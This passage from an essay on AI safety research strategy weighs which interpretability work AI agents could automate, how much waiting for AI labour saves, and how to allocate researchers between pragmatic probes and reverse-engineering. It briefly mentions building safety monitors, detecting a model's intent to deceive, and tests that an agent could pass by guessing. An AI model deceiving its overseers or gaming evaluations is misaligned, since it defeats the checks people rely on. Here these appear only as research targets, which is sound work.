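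*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, an informal ranking from May 2026, gives interpretability the top score for feedback. Its author, a newcomer to the field, was thinking of methods such as steering, where researchers can check the model's output, and expected new methods to need human insight. The two ratings probably differ because they describe different work. An agent can test a thousand probes for cyberattack requests against labelled examples, much as AlphaEvolve did for Google's monitor, but it has no comparable score for whether an explanation of a circuit is right.

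As in brain mapping, the work that people still have to do limits how much time AI can save. Even if AI did all the routine work instantly, a ten-year project would shrink to two years only if at least 80% of the work were routine. If only 60% were, it would take four years. People would also have to check the results, and checking many explanations from the same AI gives less assurance than it seems to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that research agents share weights and training data, so their errors are correlated, and a hundred agents could agree on the same wrong explanation.

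Some bottom-up problems do have a score, such as ARC's challenge to match random sampling on its 432-parameter model. Software can measure a method's error by slightly changing the weights many times and comparing the method's estimate with the true accuracy each time. An agent could work on this much as Chen's agents worked on deception benchmarks. Gao's strictest tests are less helpful for now, because every existing method scores zero and an agent couldn't tell which attempt came closer.

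For now, automation will therefore probably help most with top-down work on concepts with good labels. Neither program has good labels for an intent to deceive. One commenter on the May ranking thinks the most important parts of alignment are also the hardest to automate, with complete reverse-engineering as a possible exception. Another expects every field to become automatable at about the same time, once AI can do open-ended research at all.

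### Whether to wait for AI labour

If AI will soon do interpretability research five times faster, a year of ordinary work now saves only about ten weeks later. This is a reason to wait, or to work on methods that need few resources and are useful now. *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* accepts that later AI systems will make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. It still recommends preparing, because even a head start of a few months could let researchers use one generation of AI to make the next one safer.

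The best investments are then in work that AI labour can't easily replace. In bottom-up research, that includes defining what counts as a good explanation and building tests that an agent can't pass by guessing. In top-down research, it includes verified examples of deception. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automated researchers could help with some of this too, by testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate research. That would help most where experiments can expose a bad method.

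### The next researcher

The break-even calculation compares two projects, but the field can pursue both. Google DeepMind claims only that one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good on a practical safety problem than on reverse-engineering. Even Hendrycks doesn't want all bottom-up work to stop. Gao's commenter values pragmatic work but doesn't want the field to abandon ambitious work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that safety needs a portfolio of methods.

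For a portfolio, it matters how many people already work on each approach. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability that year. Suppose one more person adds half as much to an approach when twice as many people already work on it. With 45 people on pragmatic work and 15 on ambitious work, the first break-even figure falls from 17 to about 6. With 90 on ambitious work instead, it rises to 33. Google DeepMind says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, so even the direction of this adjustment is uncertain.

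The answer also depends on who the next researcher is. Someone at a large AI company can test a probe on an unreleased model, while an academic may have access only to small open ones. Amodei thinks interpretability suits academics well because much of it needs little compute. ARC's 432-parameter model runs on a laptop, so a mathematician could reasonably work on it even if she agreed with Nanda about what his own team should do.
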